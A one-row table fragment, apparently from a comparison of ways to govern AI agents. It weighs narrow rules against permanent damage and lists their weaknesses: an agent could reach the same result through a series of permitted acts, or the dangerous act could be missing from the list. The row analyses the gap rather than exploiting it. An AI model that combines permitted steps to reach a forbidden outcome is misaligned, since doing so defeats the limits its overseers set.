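| Narrow rules for permanent damage | Whether the agent crossed the line | Permitted acts that add up to the same result | The dangerous act is not on the list, or obeying the rule does more harm |
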